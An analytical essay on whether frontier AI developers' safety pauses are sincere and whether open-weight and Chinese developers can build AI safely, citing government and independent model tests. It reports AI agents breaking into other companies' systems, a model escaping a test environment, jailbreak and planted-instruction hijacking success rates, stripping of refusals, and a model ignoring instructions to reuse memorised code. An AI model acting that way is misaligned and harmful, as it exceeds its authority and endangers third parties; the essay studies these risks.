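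The Hindustan Times also reported that Anthropic hadn't disclosed these incidents before. That seems wrong about the break-ins themselves, since the company announced three of them in July, but some details may have been new. If so, Anthropic disclosed those details to investors in October, when securities law gave it a strong reason to be thorough, but not to the public in the summer.

The number of known accidents is a poor measure of carelessness, because a company that reviews 141,000 test runs will find more break-ins than one that reviews none. Judging companies by that number would also give them a reason to stop looking. The developers missing from the table have not necessarily been more careful.

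### What the pauses cost

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what their pauses cost, but a rough estimate helps show whether the pauses count as costly signals. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have increased that revenue by 10%, each week of delay costs about $130 million. Press reports citing unnamed sources put OpenAI's revenue at a similar level, near $70 billion a year, so the same estimate can be used for both companies.

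| Action | Rough cost | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | Up to $0.3 billion | Fear of lawsuits and investigations after the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | About $0.6 billion a month | A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product |
| Anthropic paused riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer | Probably under $0.5 billion | Fear of lawsuits after its own models' break-ins |
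| Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June | Up to $1.5 billion, and part of its lead | Publicity, or a shortage of computing power |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | About $0.8 billion | Protection of its technology from thieves |

The Mythos estimate uses the second quarter's lower revenue and ignores what partners paid for early access. The 10% is a guess, and if new models bring in three times as much, every figure triples. If the six-week delay had postponed all of Anthropic's growth, which was 45% in the third quarter, its revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. It is very unlikely that all growth was postponed, because the company kept selling new models, including two it released on 9 November.

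By any of these estimates except the last, Anthropic could easily afford the delay. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Its competitive position may matter more to it than money. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

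OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of sincerity because they followed accidents. After its agents attacked another company, almost any large firm's lawyers would have told it to stop and check. OpenAI also restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the August pause doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns that the model might act without authorisation, and OpenAI gave up a planned release days after Anthropic had launched a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5. Most companies would withdraw a product that might attack strangers' computers, so fear of liability explains the decision nearly as well as sincerity does. But a company that cared only about revenue might have released the model with a few extra filters. The news also came out through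 a Wall Street Journal report, and OpenAI would presumably have announced the decision more prominently if it had wanted publicity.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Liability is a less obvious explanation for Anthropic's delay. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic expects that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but nobody can sue over a model that Anthropic hasn't trained yet.

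Security is a better rival explanation. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was delaying training to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. A thief could remove a model's safeguards, so preventing theft serves safety, but any company would want to protect technology worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The November essay gave improving alignment as a second reason. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work, having already moved dozens. That is about 2% of its staff, a real but small sacrifice.

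The best objection, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can tell when the company will be satisfied. Tech Trenches still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where it told investors that the delay could reduce revenue and leave the company behind competitors. This counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones is open to a similar objection, because the company decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt.

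The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is even weaker evidence than it first seemed, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them.

Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that this year's warnings keep coming close to product launches and financing events. But Anthropic had many such events. Between September and November, it launched models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of the 91 days in that period, 70 were within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked suspicious too.

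A good reputation could still make up for much of the loss. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies copy the practices. If a six-week delay persuades a few of the best researchers to join, the company may gain at least as much as it loses. However, a coalition that the Center for AI Safety organised has declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory.

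A sincere company and a strategic one might both accept a delay that costs 1% of revenue and helps with recruiting. A year's delay would distinguish them much better. Even under the same cautious assumption, it would cost Anthropic nearly $7 billion in sales, and the company would almost certainly lose its place among the leading developers. No leading developer has accepted a delay on that scale.

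### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1.4% of its annual revenue, which was then $14 billion. The cost rose when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors.

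This refusal is the best evidence, among the things Anthropic has given up, that it will accept a loss on principle. Its rivals didn't have to do the same, and OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Security doesn't explain the refusal at all, and fear of liability doesn't explain it well, because angering the government exposed Anthropic to far more legal trouble than the refusal avoided.

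Reputation might explain why Anthropic didn't give in. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days, and 830,000 people paying $20 a month for a year would bring in about $200 million, which is possible for a popular app. But Anthropic's executives couldn't have known that the public would take their side, and the danger to their other sales was obvious. Many of their employees might also have left if the company had given in.

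The refusal was narrower than it may sound. The Future of Life Institute criticises several companies, including Anthropic, for seeking defence work after once banning military uses. Its experts objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Claude in the strike, but maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. Limits that allow such use, and whose observance the company can't check, protect people less than the public might assume.

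The dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in the same week that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic accepted the risk of losing a small part of its revenue, along with sales it might have made to contractors. Keeping the pledge could have meant losing its position among the leading developers. The dropped pledge is therefore better evidence than the refusal of how far to trust Anthropic with a dangerous model, because stopping work on such a model would put that same position at risk.

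## Can smaller and open developers build AI safely?

A company with a C+ for safety could still be the right one to build advanced AI if everyone else would do it worse. The leading companies' claim to be especially trustworthy therefore also depends on whether smaller or more open developers could match them on safety. If they could, the leaders' warnings about them would look much more like attempts to protect a market.

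People who argue about this often conflate three distinctions that only partly overlap: large versus small companies, closed versus open-weight models, and American versus Chinese developers.

| Developer and model | Size of developer | Weights | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Large | Closed | US |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Large | Open | US |
| Amazon's Ergo | Large | Open | US |
| Alibaba's latest flagship Qwen | Large | Closed | China |
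| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Small | Open | China |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Small | Open | China |

Comparing Claude with GLM-5.3 changes all three things at once. If GLM-5.3 does badly, we can't tell which of them is responsible.

### What safety costs a small company

Like audits, security is largely a fixed cost. A developer has to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence services whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, and it has to compete with the salaries that leading developers pay security specialists.

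Monitoring is expensive too. In August Anthropic realised that its first search for break-ins by its own models had missed some test runs with internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. If having a model read each transcript cost one cent, the wider search would cost $4.8 million, a small sum for Anthropic.

The same search would be a noticeable expense for Z.ai, a Beijing company. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million. The search would cost nearly 5% of that, and the $20 million compliance bill in the earlier example would cost 19%. But a smaller company has fewer transcripts to read, and Z.ai could probably raise the money for better security if it wanted to, since investors valued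 it at about $65 billion in July 2026.

Z.ai is also a problem for laws that use revenue thresholds. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would pass California's $500 million threshold in 2028. Until then, Z.ai, one of the most capable open-weight developers, wouldn't have to publish a safety framework even if California could enforce its law in Beijing.

Size has been a poor guide to how careful a company is. Anthropic was a fairly small startup when it published the first well-known safety framework. Meta and xAI could afford much more safety work than Z.ai, yet the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D+ and put xAI below Z.ai.

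### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard that someone has defeated, or withdraw the model. Once a company releases the weights publicly, it can no longer do these things for every copy. People can also remove the model's trained refusals. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that removing them doesn't make a model more capable but does make it answer questions it would have declined.

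The strongest part of the leaders' case is that a developer loses controls over a model once its weights are published. This applies to developers of any size or nationality. Anthropic would lose the same controls if it, or a thief, published Claude's weights. A closed model is therefore safer only while its owner can keep the weights secret, and most companies have disclosed very little about how they do that.

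Open-weight models are already being misused. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. People called the same month "Black October" because so many serious software flaws were disclosed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise then. But a disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and there may have been so many disclosures partly because defenders are finding more flaws.

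Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. Z.ai couldn't have revoked that access, whereas METR depends on Anthropic for access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that some safety research, including some of its own, requires a model's weights.

The weights don't show how a company behaves, however. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai took down its public list of the flaws GLM-5.3 found and said future findings would go through state databases. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers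 publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm gave no comparable figure for American developers, and the Chinese companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

### What government tests found

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, and that July it worked with AISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

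| Model | What the testers found | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round refusals) | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, working as an agent | 12 times more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker (hijacking) | US frontier models |
| GLM-5.2 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building an attack | Not a single figure |
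| GLM-5.2, working as an agent | No publicly known hijacking attack worked | Closed US models withstood more rounds of tailored attacks |
| Kimi K3 | Attempted hacking tasks despite its safeguards, and completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated attack on average | 28.5 steps for the best US models |

DeepSeek's very poor 2025 results don't show that open weights were the cause, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. If the 8% is an average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for American models on similar requests. So a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse far more often than DeepSeek's did, though other people can then undo the training.

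In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left on the filters that American companies add to their closed models but added none to the Chinese models. That setup was realistic for someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it at home. But the tests don't show whether Z.ai can run a safe service, because CAISI didn't test the version that Z.ai hosts and warned that results for that version might differ.

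CAISI also works for a government that wants American AI to win. When CAISI published the DeepSeek tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also reported results that don't suit that message. It found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, and in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

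The Kimi K3 results support the leading companies' worry about capability more than their claim to be careful. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, and by late July Moonshot was preparing to let anyone download Kimi K3.

Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though it didn't try to attack other companies. A few weeks earlier, The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* had reported that there was no evidence of Chinese agents escaping their operators' control, though agents at American companies had done so. Chinese companies are required to tell the public very little, so the lack of reported escapes was never good evidence that their models were better behaved.

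### Anthropic's test of a challenger

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for about two weeks to finish security checks, giving selected partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The delay was short compared with the two months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Mythos 5. Z.ai then gave up all control of the model by releasing the weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict their best hacking models to registered organisations, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

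Anthropic tested the new model, GLM-5.3, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

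Independent tests support much of this report, although an incumbent's claims about a cheap competitor deserve suspicion. Irregular, a security startup, asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three in at least one attempt, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. CAISI also considered it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

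The near tie with Mythos is more doubtful. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. In a separate assessment by Irregular, which used somewhat different tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks. A near tie doesn't make Anthropic's technology look good, but it strengthens the argument that open-weight models have become dangerous.

The bypass rates matter less than they seem to, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals. Even a model that resisted all of Anthropic's tricks wouldn't have stopped a determined hacker for long.

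Some of GLM-5.3's bad behaviour isn't unique to open or Chinese models. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular tested the model's ability to find flaws, and code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model sometimes reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on remembered code.

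### Safety work outside the leading companies

If people can strip out refusals, a developer that wants to release weights safely needs a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this idea by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a small non-profit, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

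The method doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt. The models tested were also much smaller than frontier models, and hacking knowledge would be harder to filter out than biology, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what it needs to attack it. Still, a non-profit and a public institute produced one of the more promising ideas for making open weights safer, which is evidence against the view that only frontier companies can do useful safety research.

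Chinese companies have begun doing something similar. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders will be able to check whether the ability is gone or just harder to reach by retraining the open-weight models and seeing whether it comes back.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up an Alignment & Preparedness team, according to Tom's Hardware. This counts against the idea that only American companies care about alignment. It isn't evidence about small developers, because ByteDance is one of the largest technology companies in the world.

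These companies also have motives other than safety. Their changes followed signals from Beijing, and in October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Alibaba's decision to keep its latest flagship's weights private may reduce misuse, but it also makes customers pay Alibaba for the full model. Critics who suspect Anthropic of using safety to protect its sales should be just as suspicious of Alibaba.

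### How long a lead protects anyone

A company's restrictions on a dangerous model protect the public only until a less careful developer releases an equally capable one. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with earlier closed models that performed about as well and compared their release dates. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

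| Estimate | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro | General | About 2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
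| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 (93 days) |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | General | About 6 (177 days) |

The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by a factor of four because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public. The last two rows also show that developers who are behind aren't always small or Chinese. Amazon has far more money than Moonshot, but its open-weight model was about three months further behind.

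A gap of a few months still matters when models improve quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader could complete tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. Defenders with access to the best closed models would therefore keep an advantage over attackers who use open ones, provided the defenders used those closed models.

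But the difference can be small in practice. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's open-weight model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27. But each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker using DeepSeek's could afford to try several times.

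Mythos is the best example of what exclusive control can achieve. By late September Anthropic was warning that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and GLM-5.3 was released in August, so its head start was roughly six months. Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic's partners used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That is a real benefit, though the flaws still have to be fixed after they are found.

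To protect the public for much longer than six months, the leading companies would need governments to restrict open-weight releases. That would also remove their cheapest competition, so they have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to support it. But an American law couldn't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it would be hard to enforce against developers in Beijing. Chinese export controls might do more to stop the release of dangerous Chinese models than any law Anthropic or OpenAI could persuade Congress to pass.

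### The risk of relying on a few companies

Limiting advanced AI to a few careful developers also has risks. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A hospital in Kenya whose software relied on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement immediately, while one that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

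Another danger, which Ilya Sutskever saw in 2017, is that whoever controls the technology could use it to become a dictator. Open weights make that harder by giving other people capable models of their own. Andrew Ng's estimate of the extinction risk also relies on there being other capable systems, since he gave them a 99% chance of stopping an AI that went rogue. That figure is much less plausible if two or three companies run all the capable systems and train them in much the same way.

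Having more developers also creates more chances for a serious mistake. Suppose each company that holds a dangerous model has a 5% chance of having it stolen each year. With three such companies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 14%, and with ten it is about 40%. People who are deeply worried about AI disagree about whether the greater danger is a catastrophe caused by one careless developer, which is a reason to have fewer developers, or a single company or system that nobody can resist, which is a reason to have more. A preference for open weights therefore doesn't show that someone takes the risk lightly.
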